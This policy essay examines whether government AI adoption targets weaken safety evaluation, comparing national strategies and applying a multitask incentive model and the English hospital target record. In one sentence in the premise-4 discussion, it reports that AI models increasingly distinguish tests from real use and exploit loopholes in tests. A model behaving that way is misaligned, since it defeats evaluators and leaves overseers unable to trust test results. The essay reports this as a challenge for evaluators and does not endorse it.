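# Do government AI adoption targets undermine safety evaluation?

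## The question and its terms

On 4 June 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney launched *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In it, his government commits to raising the share of businesses that use artificial intelligence (AI) from 12 to 60 percent by 2034 and to spending $50 million on an institute that tests AI models for safety.

Nearly seventy countries have a national AI strategy, according to an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) count cited in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026). Governments write these strategies mostly to promote growth and make public services cheaper. Britain founded a state institute to test advanced AI in November 2023, and several other governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada, have since begun looking for dangers in it too. The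 worry is that the push for adoption undermines this testing. A government that has told voters that AI use will rise fivefold has a reason to dislike test results that would slow the rise, and the people who run the tests often work for that government. But having a reason is very different from acting on it, and much of the dispute depends on words that people use loosely.

### The terms

An adoption target is a government's stated figure for how many firms, people, devices or public bodies should use AI by a given date, such as Canada's 60 percent by 2034. A promise to "encourage" AI use is not a target, because nobody could show that the government had missed it.

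Safety evaluation means testing or reviewing an AI system, before or after release, for whether it causes or enables harm, in order to inform a decision. Experts often use "evaluation" more broadly. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, applies the word to any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, which would include a test of how neatly a model writes code. The report also describes a case that fits the narrower sense. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons, and released them with added safeguards.

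An evaluator is a body that carries out or orders safety evaluations, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whether or not it can forbid anything. A promoter is a body whose job is to increase the use of a technology. Britain's AI Taskforce, in the prime minister's office, is a promoter because it leads on AI adoption across the public sector, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

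A dual mandate is a legal or political duty on one body both to promote a technology and to keep it safe. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had one since its founding, as its statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to guard against misuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends the same combination for a future world agency on AI, so a dual mandate is not a flaw by definition. Dual mandates still have a poor reputation, however. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the Cato Institute recounts, critics faulted Japan's former nuclear safety agency for both promoting and overseeing nuclear power.

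"Conflict of interest" has a usual official meaning and a wider one. The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* define it as a clash between an official's public duty and private interests that could improperly influence the official's work, as when an inspector owns shares in the company she inspects. An adoption target is nobody's private interest, so this definition would rule out a conflict from the start. The wider, institutional sense covers any position in which a body's other duties or rewards could bias its safety judgement, whether or not they do. An example would be a testing institute whose budget depends on the minister who answers for the adoption target. The OECD's *The Governance of Regulators* comes close to this sense when it cites a standard that regulatory decisions be free of "conflict of interest, bias or improper influence".

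The OECD guidelines distinguish a conflict of interest from misconduct, which occurs when an official's private interest has actually distorted her work. The same distinction applies to AI evaluators, so evidence that an evaluator has conflicting interests does not establish that its test results are distorted.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) insist that it happens "by the intent and action of the industry itself", and that the fact that an industry benefits from regulation does not prove capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct American agency that controlled which airlines could fly, comes closest to meeting their standard, but they question the evidence even there. The risk also exists for AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a continuing problem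 for state testing institutes, which need companies' cooperation to access the newest models and may become less willing to enforce rules as a result. But a government that pressures its own testers to help it meet its growth target has not captured them, since the pressure comes from the state. Capture and government pressure can occur together, for instance when companies lobby for the target. They need different remedies, because a rule that stops testers from moving straight into industry jobs does not stop a minister from pressuring them.

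### Four kinds of safety evaluation

An adoption target would put pressure on different kinds of evaluation at different points. AI safety institutes test advanced models and advise governments, usually without power to block a release. Some have dropped "safety" from their names, including Britain's, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. In one recent study, it found that two recent models that anyone can download performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Conclusions from this kind of research involve a good deal of judgement. A manager eager to please could soften them or choose a less awkward topic, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

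Legal conformity checks leave ministers less room to influence the findings. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company that wants to sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must first establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the state only requires the check and the company carries it out, so a minister has no draft report to soften. Pressure would instead affect which products the law counts as high-risk, how much a company must show, and when the duty starts.

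A public body also ought to check a system before using it. A police force that wants a language model to summarise witness statements has to find out how often the summaries mislead. The same organisation, and sometimes the same managers, both adopt and evaluate the system, and a target can apply to them directly. Relins and Birks, who write about British policing, argue that the check is especially fragile for general-purpose AI, meaning models that will attempt any task a user can put into words. A facial-recognition tool's error rate can be calculated, but there is no agreed standard for scoring a written summary, which can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. The force therefore has to choose how thoroughly to check. They add that withdrawing a tool is difficult once staff depend on it and leaders have publicly promised productivity gains. Their argument is based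 on how the technology works, and they do not measure the effect of any target on any force.

Monitoring after release means tracking a system's performance and effects in real use. Wider adoption could improve it, since more users produce more incidents to learn from. But wider adoption also makes it harder to act on what monitoring finds, because a fault that is a nuisance to correct when a tenth of firms rely on a system becomes a national problem when most of them do.

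### What "undermine" can mean

A target might lead to less evaluation, with testers examining fewer systems, having fewer colleagues or less time, or starting later than planned. This is the easiest damage to count, although budgets alone can be misleading. Canada's $50 million pays for more testing than the country had before, but if AI systems spread faster than the institute grows, the share that gets tested could still fall.

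Adoption targets might make safety evaluation worse without changing the number of tests. Testers could pick easier questions, stop at the first reassuring answer or word their findings mildly. None of this would show up in staff numbers or spending. To detect it, someone would have to repeat the tests, compare drafts with published versions, or wait for harms that a competent test would have caught.

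Officials may also undermine safety evaluation by ignoring sound, clearly reported results and putting the system into use anyway. This can happen even in a country with excellent testers. This sense of "undermine" is the hardest to judge fairly, because a government may read a worrying report, weigh it against the benefits and openly accept the risk, and evaluation is meant to inform that choice. Better signs of neglect are that officials decided before they had the findings, or that nobody gave reasons that address the findings.

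All three are comparisons with what would have happened without the target, which is hard to establish. The Canadian government, for example, announced its funding for testing and its target for business use in the same strategy. A government with no interest in adoption might have spent nothing on testing.

### The argument in four premises

The case that adoption targets undermine safety evaluation runs as follows.

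1. Governments commit more firmly to uptake than to safety.
2. Such commitments can change an evaluator's behaviour.
3. AI evaluators are open to that pressure.
4. Safety evaluation of AI has in fact suffered.

Premises 1 to 3 give a reason to expect adoption targets to damage safety evaluation, and premise 4 is that this damage has occurred. A reader could accept the first three but find no damage so far, and precautions might still be justified. A reader could also agree that evaluation has got worse but attribute the decline to something other than the targets.

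For premise 1, a commitment can be firm because it has a number, a date, a named person who answers for the result, money, or legal force. Strategies that give most of these to adoption and few to safety would support the premise. Canada's goal for business use of AI has a number and a year, while its pledge on testing has a sum of money but no number of models to test. Binding safety law would be evidence against the premise. It weighs more than a tally of figures suggests, because missing an adoption target brings a government bad press, but breaking its own statute can land it in court.

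Premise 2 draws most of its support from outside AI. The law professor Eric Biber argues in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that agencies with several goals neglect those that are hard to measure when these conflict with more measurable ones. According to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008), he thinks this happens because success on the hard-to-measure goals brings few rewards. Firms that use AI are easier to count than harms that never happened. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of American federal agencies, found that agencies with more programmes to balance performed worse. Much of the trouble came from agencies that had to support and restrain the same people or firms, which left staff unsure of the priorities. That study concerns mandates, not numerical targets. The closest test would be an evaluator whose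 work changed after a target was introduced while its staff, its legal powers and the technology stayed much the same.

The premise would be weaker if evaluators had kept their standards under a comparable target, or if promotion and safety helped each other. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows with a formal model that one body with two competing missions can do better than two separate bodies, because the work may need coordination. Governments go further and deny that promotion and safety conflict. The Government of Canada writes that "Trust is not a brake on innovation", and the international network of testing institutes, in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, presents shared testing methods as support for "confident adoption". If they are right, a minister with a target has a motive to fund good testers. Direct evidence about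 people who evaluate AI is scarce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts of interest as manageable through disclosure and recusal, finds political and ideological ones harder to contain, and asks for research on when evaluators give way to them.

Premise 3 can be checked against organisation charts, statutes and budgets. It gains support wherever a body that promotes AI adoption controls an evaluator's budget, remit or leadership. In July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, Britain moved AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute together into the Cabinet Office. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the institute has no founding statute to protect it. The institute also cannot compel a company to disclose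 anything or stop a release. Evaluators with their own legislation, protected budgets and a duty to publish would count against the premise. Because the institute cannot block a product, it is easy to ignore, but ministers with a target to meet also have less reason to interfere with it.

Premise 4 requires that safety evaluation declined and that the adoption target contributed to the decline. Cancelled tests, shortened reviews, postponed safety duties and overruled findings would show a decline. If the volume and quality of evaluation held steady or rose after a target took effect, that would count against the premise. The target's contribution is harder to show, because AI evaluation also faces problems that adoption targets did not cause. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become more difficult, since models more often distinguish tests from real use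 and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Carpenter and Moss found the same problem with claims of regulatory capture, where people often treat a plausible motive as proof. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could refute, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry's actions were strong enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift. To apply their test to adoption targets, an analyst would need to establish what sound evaluation would have looked like in a given case, how far the actual evaluation fell short, and how much of the shortfall came from the target. Official papers that give the target as the reason for cutting evaluation would be the most direct evidence of the target's effect. Without such papers, the timing of the change and a comparison with countries that have similar technology but no target can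 help.

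## What national AI strategies promise on uptake and on safety

Canada, the European Union, China and South Korea have each published a numerical target for AI uptake and a year for reaching it. The United Kingdom, Australia and the United States also want more AI use but have set no national percentage. The simplest way to test Premise 1, that governments commit more firmly to uptake than to safety, is to compare the two kinds of promise.

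Canada's figures come from the strategy that Carney launched in June 2026. The EU set its target in a 2022 law, Decision (EU) 2022/2481, and the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports progress towards it. China's figures are in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the AI Plus Opinions, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, addressed to every province and ministry. South Korea's finance minister announced the country's main figure in September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption Rate in Manufacturing to Reach 40% by 2030* (2025). South Korea's dated safety tasks are in the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the Korea AI Action Plan. For Britain and Australia, the main documents are the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’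 AI Adoption Plans* (2026) and the Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025).

| Government | Figure | What it counts | Baseline | Deadline | Responsible body | Safety commitment | Measure and date for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 60% | Businesses that have adopted AI tools | 12%, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2034 | Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation | $50 million for the AI Safety Institute; a certification scheme | Neither |
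| European Union | 75% | Enterprises using cloud computing, big data or AI | AI alone: 7.7% in 2021, 20.0% in 2025 | 2030 | European Commission and member states | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Legal requirements with dates, some now later than planned |
| China | Over 70%, then over 90% | Smart devices and AI agents, undefined | None | 2027 and 2030 | National Development and Reform Commission | Better risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response | Neither |
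| South Korea | 40% | Manufacturers using AI | Under 5% in 2025 | 2030 | Ministry of Strategy and Finance | Safeguards for AI agents; a testbed for attacking public-sector AI | Dates (end of 2026, mid-2027), no measure of results |
| United Kingdom | None ("fastest AI adopter in the G7") | Not specified | None | None | Cabinet Office and science department | AI Security Institute's testing; guidance on AI assurance | Neither |
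| Australia | None | Tracks use by small and medium-sized firms | Over a third | None | National AI Centre | AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI | Neither |
| United States | None | Not specified | None | None | Several federal agencies | Tests of advanced models for national-security risks | Neither |

### What the figures count

Canada's AI adoption target may not measure the same thing as its current adoption figure. Statistics Canada found that 12 percent of businesses used AI "to produce goods or services" between mid-2024 and mid-2025, while the target is for 60 percent to "have adopted AI tools". A plumber who drafts invoices with a chatbot has adopted an AI tool, but he might truthfully tell Statistics Canada that he does not use AI to produce his service. The difference could be large, because the Government of Canada also reports that nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized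 firms have experimented with generative AI. Canada is already most of the way to its target if officials in 2034 count everyone who has tried a chatbot at work, but use has to rise fivefold if they repeat the Statistics Canada question. *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026), a Canadian Science Policy Centre opinion piece, dismisses the target as "made for the headlines".

Comparing the EU's 20 percent AI uptake with its 75 percent target overstates the gap, because the target is not for AI alone. Under the 2022 law, at least 75 percent of enterprises should take up cloud computing, big data or AI, so a firm that uses cloud computing but no AI counts. According to the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), 46.7 percent of enterprises use cloud computing and 39.9 percent use data analytics. At least 46.7 percent therefore already qualify,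 and the EU could reach its target without any more firms taking up AI.

The Commission does track AI separately, though. AI use grew faster between 2021 and 2025 than any other measure in its progress table. In the last of those years it rose by 48 percent, from about 13.5 to 20 percent of enterprises. The Commission also sends each member state yearly recommendations, so a country that lags on AI will hear about it regardless of what the law counts.

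The Chinese figures are the highest and the hardest to interpret. They cover "new generation smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents", meaning software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The State Council's list of devices includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. The English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese original uses *pujilü*, which means how widespread something is, for both. The State Council does not explain what the 70 percent is a share of. It could be the share of people who own such a device, the share of phones in use that run AI, or the share of firms that employ agents. A phone maker could raise the share of AI phones by adding an assistant in a software update, without any factory changing how it works. There is no baseline either, so an outsider could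 not tell whether 70 percent is ambitious or whether China had missed it.

Chinese ministries have since set goals that are easier to check. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists industry targets for 2027 of 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications. The industry ministry also wants its software programme to reach 20,000 larger software firms by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Sets 2030 Targets to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Integration* (2026). These targets count what the state and industry supply, and would not show how many people use it.

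Estimates of South Korea's current AI use vary widely. Its finance minister put AI use among manufacturers at under 5 percent in 2025 and promised 40 percent by 2030, along with 500 "AI factories", up from 26 in 2024. Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* reports that 51.8 percent of Korean workers have used generative AI for work. The paper's Korean edition, from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites an OECD figure of 28 percent for firms with ten or more employees, the highest in the OECD. All three numbers could be right, since a worker may use a chatbot at a firm that has no AI in its production line, and manufacturers are only some of the firms in the OECD's count. The government also wants AI-based "smart agriculture" to grow from 16 percent in 2024 to 35 percent by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's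 *AI-Powered Smart Agriculture Adoption Rate to Reach 35%*.

Britain aims to become the fastest AI adopter in the G7, the group of seven large, rich democracies, but it sets no numerical target for adoption and no date. "Fastest" could mean the highest level of use or the steepest rise. The figures the government gives are for the help it offers, chiefly training for 10 million workers by 2030 and over £200 million for schemes to support adoption. The Cabinet Office is now listed ahead of the science department as publisher of the *AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the advice from eight business leaders that the government was responding to.

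The Australian Government tracks AI uptake but sets no target for it. It reports that over a third of small and medium-sized firms use AI and that 40 percent of organisations in cities are adopting it, compared with 29 percent in the regions. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists measures for federal agencies to carry out, but sets no target for the share of firms or people using AI by a given year.

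### What a count of users leaves out

If 60 of a town's 100 firms used AI to draft letters, the town would meet Canada's target, but a safety evaluator would find little there worth testing. A town where only ten firms used AI, but used it to screen job applicants, approve loans and calculate drug doses, would fall far short of the target and have much more that could go wrong.

A country's expected harm from AI is the sum, across all uses, of the number of people affected multiplied by the chance of an error and the damage an error does. An adoption rate records only whether each firm uses AI at all, not who is affected, how often the system fails or how bad a failure is. The rate stays the same when a firm that used AI for spelling starts using it to dismiss staff.

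Adoption counts also miss much of what governments hope to gain from AI. The UK government writes that the real gains will come from "deep adoption", such as production lines that adjust their own maintenance and energy use, and that many firms today use AI for tasks like drafting emails. The Government of Canada describes a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients and warns staff when someone is about to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital turned it on. A count of adopters treats a system like that the same as a chatbot subscription.

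A government that cared only about its adoption percentage would have reason to favour cheap, harmless uses of AI, since they count as much as dangerous ones and are easier to spread. But Canada also expects AI to help raise GDP by 3 percent, or nearly $200 billion, and uses such as drafting letters are unlikely to produce that growth. This economic goal gives ministers a reason to want AI in hospitals, power grids and lending, where mistakes do more harm and testing takes longer. Any pressure on evaluators is therefore more likely to come from the economic goal than from the adoption target.

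### How the documents join uptake and safety

The Canadian strategy presents safety mainly as a means to wider use. The government calls safety "the most fundamental form of trust" and writes that "Trust makes adoption possible". It cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI, and concludes that low trust and low literacy are "the binding constraints" on deeper use. Whether safety work speeds up adoption is an empirical question, but people can trust a dangerous product or distrust a safe one, so raising trust is a different goal from improving safety. An institute that exists to raise trust does its job by publishing reassuring results, which can conflict with the need to publish alarming ones when it finds hazards.

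The Canadian government also writes that "The risks of AI are real" and promises new privacy and online safety laws to protect people's rights, whether or not those laws increase uptake. It wants the institute's evaluations to be "transparent", which would make it harder to hide a bad result. In June 2026 Liz Kendall, as Britain's technology secretary, stated the same link between confidence and uptake more bluntly, writing that AI would spread only if people "have the confidence this technology is safe". Read literally, this makes uptake depend on people's belief that AI is safe rather than on its actual safety.

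In the AI Plus Opinions, the State Council asks officials to "refine application trial-and-error and fault tolerance management systems", which could loosen safety checks. The phrase appears in a point about helping developers and follows a call for incentive policies, so the natural reading is that people who try out AI and fail should not face the usual penalties. Such leniency can make AI safer, because staff who do not fear punishment are more willing to report faults. It can also excuse someone who installed a system without checking it. The State Council does not distinguish between errors made after a proper test and errors made without one.

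In a later point of the Opinions devoted to safety, the State Council asks for "forward-looking assessment, monitoring, and handling" of risks such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms, and for stricter management of riskier systems. Elsewhere it asks for better assessment of what models can do, but to improve the models rather than to evaluate their safety. It wants AI to enter government services in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way and health care in an orderly one, but it wants industry to "vigorously develop" smart devices and calls for "widespread application" of devices and agents in finance, law and transport. The two percentages apply to devices and agents, which it writes about with the least caution.

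Australia sets no percentage target for adoption, but its plan has a sentence that resembles the Chinese call for tolerance, listing "risk aversion" as a barrier to AI in the public service alongside long-term contracts and institutional inertia. The plan has no method for distinguishing habitual caution from a manager's refusal to use an untested tool. Every agency will have a Chief AI Officer to drive adoption, and the government will track and report AI use. The government also promises training in safe use and has a responsible AI policy for its own departments, so managers face some pressure to be careful as well as to adopt AI.

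South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee expects AI agents and robots to spread, so it asks the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare safeguards against malfunctions, abuse of access rights and leaks of personal data by the end of 2026. However, adoption does not have to wait for these safeguards, and a factory could still install agents if the safeguards were late.

The European Commission comes closest to admitting that safety and speed can conflict. It cites a survey in which about four in five Europeans wanted AI carefully regulated for safety, even if this slows developers down. It also lists the AI Act's "trust framework" among the EU's competitive strengths, alongside new computing centres. Canada and Britain present safety and speed as supporting each other. Neither Canada nor China makes progress towards its percentage target for AI adoption depend on any safety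 result.

### How firm the commitments are

Premise 1 fits Canada best. Besides the target for business use, the strategy's list of outcomes gives a figure and a year for new jobs (250,000 by 2031), but neither for its promise to protect Canadians from AI risks. Spending also favours adoption. The Government of Canada will spend $500 million to expand a regional programme for AI adoption and commercialisation, and the state-owned Business Development Bank has a $500 million programme to help smaller firms finance AI tools. The safety institute gets $50 million. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because equipping thousands of firms costs more than testing a few dozen models, and the bank's programme offers help with financing rather than grants. A better sign of firmness is whether the government has specified what the money should achieve. It has for adoption, but for safety it has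 not specified how soon the institute should publish or when the new certification scheme for trustworthy AI products should open.

The ministers who set Canada's 60 percent target may never have to answer for it, because at least one general election will come before the deadline. The Prime Minister described the strategy as a five-year programme of laws and spending, which ends around 2031, three years before the target's deadline.

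In China, the Opinions support the premise, since they set percentages and years for uptake but not for safety. The State Council assigns coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and tells all regions and departments to ensure "tangible results". The manufacturing plan likewise sets numerical targets for models, agents and datasets, while its aim for safety is to "comprehensively enhance" governance. But these are planning documents, and China also has binding controls. The Opinions mention existing systems for security assessment and official filing of AI, which the State Council wants to "optimize". That could mean making them stricter or quicker. The premise therefore holds for the plans, but the plans are weak evidence about the Chinese state as a whole.

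South Korea's AI action plan sets deadlines for safety work, as it does for its other recommendations. The National AI Strategy Committee approved the plan on 25 February 2026, according to Financial News' *Action Plan to Become a Top Three Global AI Power Kicks Off* (2026). It makes 326 recommendations to ministries, 266 of them due by the end of 2026. The science ministry has until then to set up continuous checks on Korea's home-grown AI models. The National Intelligence Service has until mid-2027 to build a testbed for red-teaming, in which private security firms and ethical hackers attack public-sector AI to find its weaknesses. The privacy regulator has until the end of 2027 to prepare safeguards for high-impact AI that learns from personal data.

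These are deadlines for producing a plan or a facility. A ministry could meet every one of them even if the tests found nothing or nobody read the results. The 40 percent target for manufacturers requires an actual result, so the promise on uptake is still more demanding. One safety-related item in the Korean plan does have a percentage. The science ministry is to raise investment in next-generation security technology, including AI and quantum technology, to about 3 percent of the research budget by the end of 2030. Most of that investment concerns defending systems against attackers, and it would not pay specifically for finding out whether an AI system harms the people who use it.

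The EU is the clearest evidence against the premise. Its adoption target is set in law, but that law binds only governments and EU institutions, so companies can ignore AI without breaking it. Enforcement is light. By the European Commission's latest count, member states had addressed 64 percent of the 186 recommendations it made to individual countries across all its digital goals, and only 11 percent through significant policy changes. The AI Act, by contrast, binds companies that sell high-risk systems. The EU has postponed some of those duties, but a firm will still face legal consequences for selling an unsafe hiring tool. The EU's safety rules therefore have more legal force than its adoption target, even though it sets more numerical goals for uptake.

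Britain, Australia and the United States give the premise little support because they set no numerical adoption targets against which to compare their safety promises. Britain may even be firmer on safety than on adoption, since its AI Security Institute already has staff, money and access to leading models, while it has not said how it would measure its hope of being the fastest adopter in the G7. Australia has set neither a number of tests for its new safety institute nor a number of adopters for its National AI Centre.

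The imbalance, where it exists, also has an innocent explanation, which is that users are easier to count than accidents that never happened. A crude safety figure could also do harm, since an institute with a quota of models to test would have an incentive to pick easy ones. These problems explain why governments do not publish targets for harm avoided, but not why safety commitments lack dates. South Korea set a deadline for building its capacity to evaluate AI, and Canada could have done the same for its certification scheme.

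## How a target could weaken an evaluator's work

If an adoption target weakens safety evaluation, as assumed in premise 2, it does so by changing what officials gain from each part of their jobs, without instructing anyone to test less. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem for a worker with several duties whose employer can measure only some of them.

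Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics preferred a flat salary because they thought teachers would otherwise neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even though bonuses make people work harder. A teacher who responds strongly to a bonus will take time from unrewarded work. If the unmeasured part of a job is essential and competes for the same attention, the best contract has no bonus.

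### A worked example

Suppose an official divides her effort between promoting AI (a) and evaluating it (e). She chooses both to maximise

A·a + E·e − ½(a² + e²) − g·a·e

A and E are her rewards for each unit of effort. A might be a promotion or praise from the minister. E may be little more than professional pride, because her superiors cannot easily see when evaluation is done well. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is harder for her than the last. The number g, between −1 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. It is positive if work on one makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier.

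At her best choice, a little more of either task would bring her as much cost as reward, so A = a + g·e and E = e + g·a. Solving the two equations for e gives

e = (E − g·A) / (1 − g²)

The table shows what happens when E stays at 1 and a new adoption target raises A from 1 to 1.5.

| g | Evaluation effort at A = 1 | Evaluation effort at A = 1.5 | Adoption effort at A = 1 | Adoption effort at A = 1.5 |
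|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 (tasks are independent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, the target halves her evaluation effort even though nobody has cut the reward for evaluating. Her total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so a superior who saw only that total would think things had improved. If A reached 2, she would stop evaluating. When the tasks help each other, the same target makes her evaluate more. The sign of g therefore determines whether the target raises or lowers her evaluation effort, and the size of g determines by how much. At g = 0.1, the same target would lower her evaluation effort only from 0.91 to 0.86.

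Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward for the measured task should be. With the costs above and accurate measurement, their formula reduces to A = B₁ − g·B₂, where B₁ is the value to the public of a unit of adoption effort and B₂ the value of a unit of evaluation effort. If B₁ is 1.5 and B₂ is 1, A should be 1.5 when the tasks are independent (g = 0), 1 when g is 0.5, and 2 when g is −0.5. So a government that considers only the value of adoption will set the reward too high if the tasks compete and too low if they help each other.

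In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the sign of g depends on whether one task makes the other harder or easier for the worker, not on whether the employer gains more from having both. A country might well gain most from AI that is both widespread and carefully tested, but that doesn't reduce the work of an official who has six weeks to install a system. Promotion and evaluation compete when they need the same staff, or when a bad test result would undo months of adoption work. They help each other when they share groundwork. For example, a hospital needs a list of every AI tool on its wards both to spread the useful tools and to check the risky ones.

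The example fits a manager in a public body who must both install a tool and check it. At a dedicated testing institute nobody promotes AI, so the model applies instead to the minister who divides money and attention between the institute and the adoption programme.

### Why agencies do not correct the imbalance

Biber applies this reasoning to American federal agencies, treating Congress as the employer and the agency as the worker. Congress cannot pay an agency a bonus, but it can cut a budget or summon an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber argues that agencies will neglect hard-to-measure goals even if no industry has captured them and they sincerely share Congress's aims. Congress cannot be sure of their sincerity, so it rewards what it can see. By the same logic, an adoption target could distort the work of honest evaluators who believe in their job.

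An agency could avoid this problem by finding a better way to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why agencies often fail to. Some goals, such as scenic beauty, are hard to measure. Others cost too much to measure. In the 1980s, a researcher estimated that tracking one bird species in one national forest could cost over a million dollars a year. Agencies also pay less than private firms, so they attract staff by offering a mission, and people who joined for one mission may have little interest in measuring another. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds that agencies with more programmes do worse, and these difficulties may help to explain why.

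Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress first told it to protect water supplies and produce timber, then added wildlife and recreation in 1960 and stronger environmental duties in 1976. The Service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. President Reagan and the committees that controlled the Service's budget also wanted more timber, so the case does not isolate the effect of measurement. But this political pressure makes the case a closer parallel to an adoption target, which also comes from elected politicians.

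### Six ways evaluation could suffer

The Forest Service failed to collect inconvenient information, which is one kind of damage. An adoption target could harm safety evaluation in at least six ways, illustrated here with invented cases.

- Fewer staff. A science ministry employs 30 engineers to test AI systems. After the government announces its target, the ministry moves 12 of them to a helpdesk for firms that want to install AI. The remaining 18 work as carefully as before but test fewer systems.
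- Less time. A health ministry has promised AI triage in 200 clinics by December. The evaluators planned three months of tests, but the supplier delivers late and the deadline stays put, so they have five weeks. They drop the tests on patients who speak little of the national language. Drug regulators also work to review deadlines.
- A lower bar. A benefits agency plans to reject any fraud detector that wrongly flags more than one honest claimant in 100. The only product on offer flags three. The agency changes its limit to three and approves the product, and every figure in its report is accurate.
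- A narrower question. An education ministry tests whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, and it does. The ministry does not test whether pupils learn less when the tutor does their homework.
- Silence about results. A testing institute discovers that a simple trick makes a popular customer-service system reveal personal data. The report is due in the week when the minister will celebrate the millionth business to adopt AI. The institute delays it by four months, and meanwhile thousands more firms install the system.
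- No follow-up. A city council approves a chatbot that gives housing advice, on condition that staff check it again after six months. By then they are busy installing the next tool, which counts towards the council's target, while a second check of the chatbot does not. The supplier has changed the underlying model twice.

More money could replace lost staff and, if it came early enough, make up for lost time. It would help much less with a lower standard, a narrower question or silence, because in those cases the evaluators are able to find a problem but somebody does not want to hear about it.

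### Measuring evaluation has its own cost

The worked example suggests raising the reward for evaluation along with the reward for adoption. With g at 0.5, raising E from 1 to 1.25 would restore evaluation effort to 0.67 even with the target in place. But a government needs some measure of evaluation to reward it, and people respond differently to a measure once their careers depend on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in British monetary policy, when the government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Goodhart's law is that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when a government starts using it to control people, because they change how they behave. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) applies the law to public services.

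Suppose that AI systems that pass a ministry's safety check have half as many serious faults as those that fail. The pass rate is then a useful sign of safety. If the prime minister demands that 90 percent of government systems pass, officials can comply by fixing faults, by making the check easier or by submitting only simple systems for testing. The pass rate will rise in each case, so the prime minister will no longer be able to learn much about safety from it.

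### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

The English health service provides unusually good evidence of how targets affect the people who work under them. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each hospital trust and similar organisation a single public star rating based on about 50 measures, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results risked losing their jobs under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror".

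Reported performance improved quickly. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. In March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

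The ambulance figures show that a target's effect depends on what happens to those who miss it. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the government made the same target a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent. Canada's 60 percent target for business use of AI may be more like the ambulance target before the star ratings, unless someone's job comes to depend on meeting it.

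Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of entry. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients got through within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed recalled getting through in that time.

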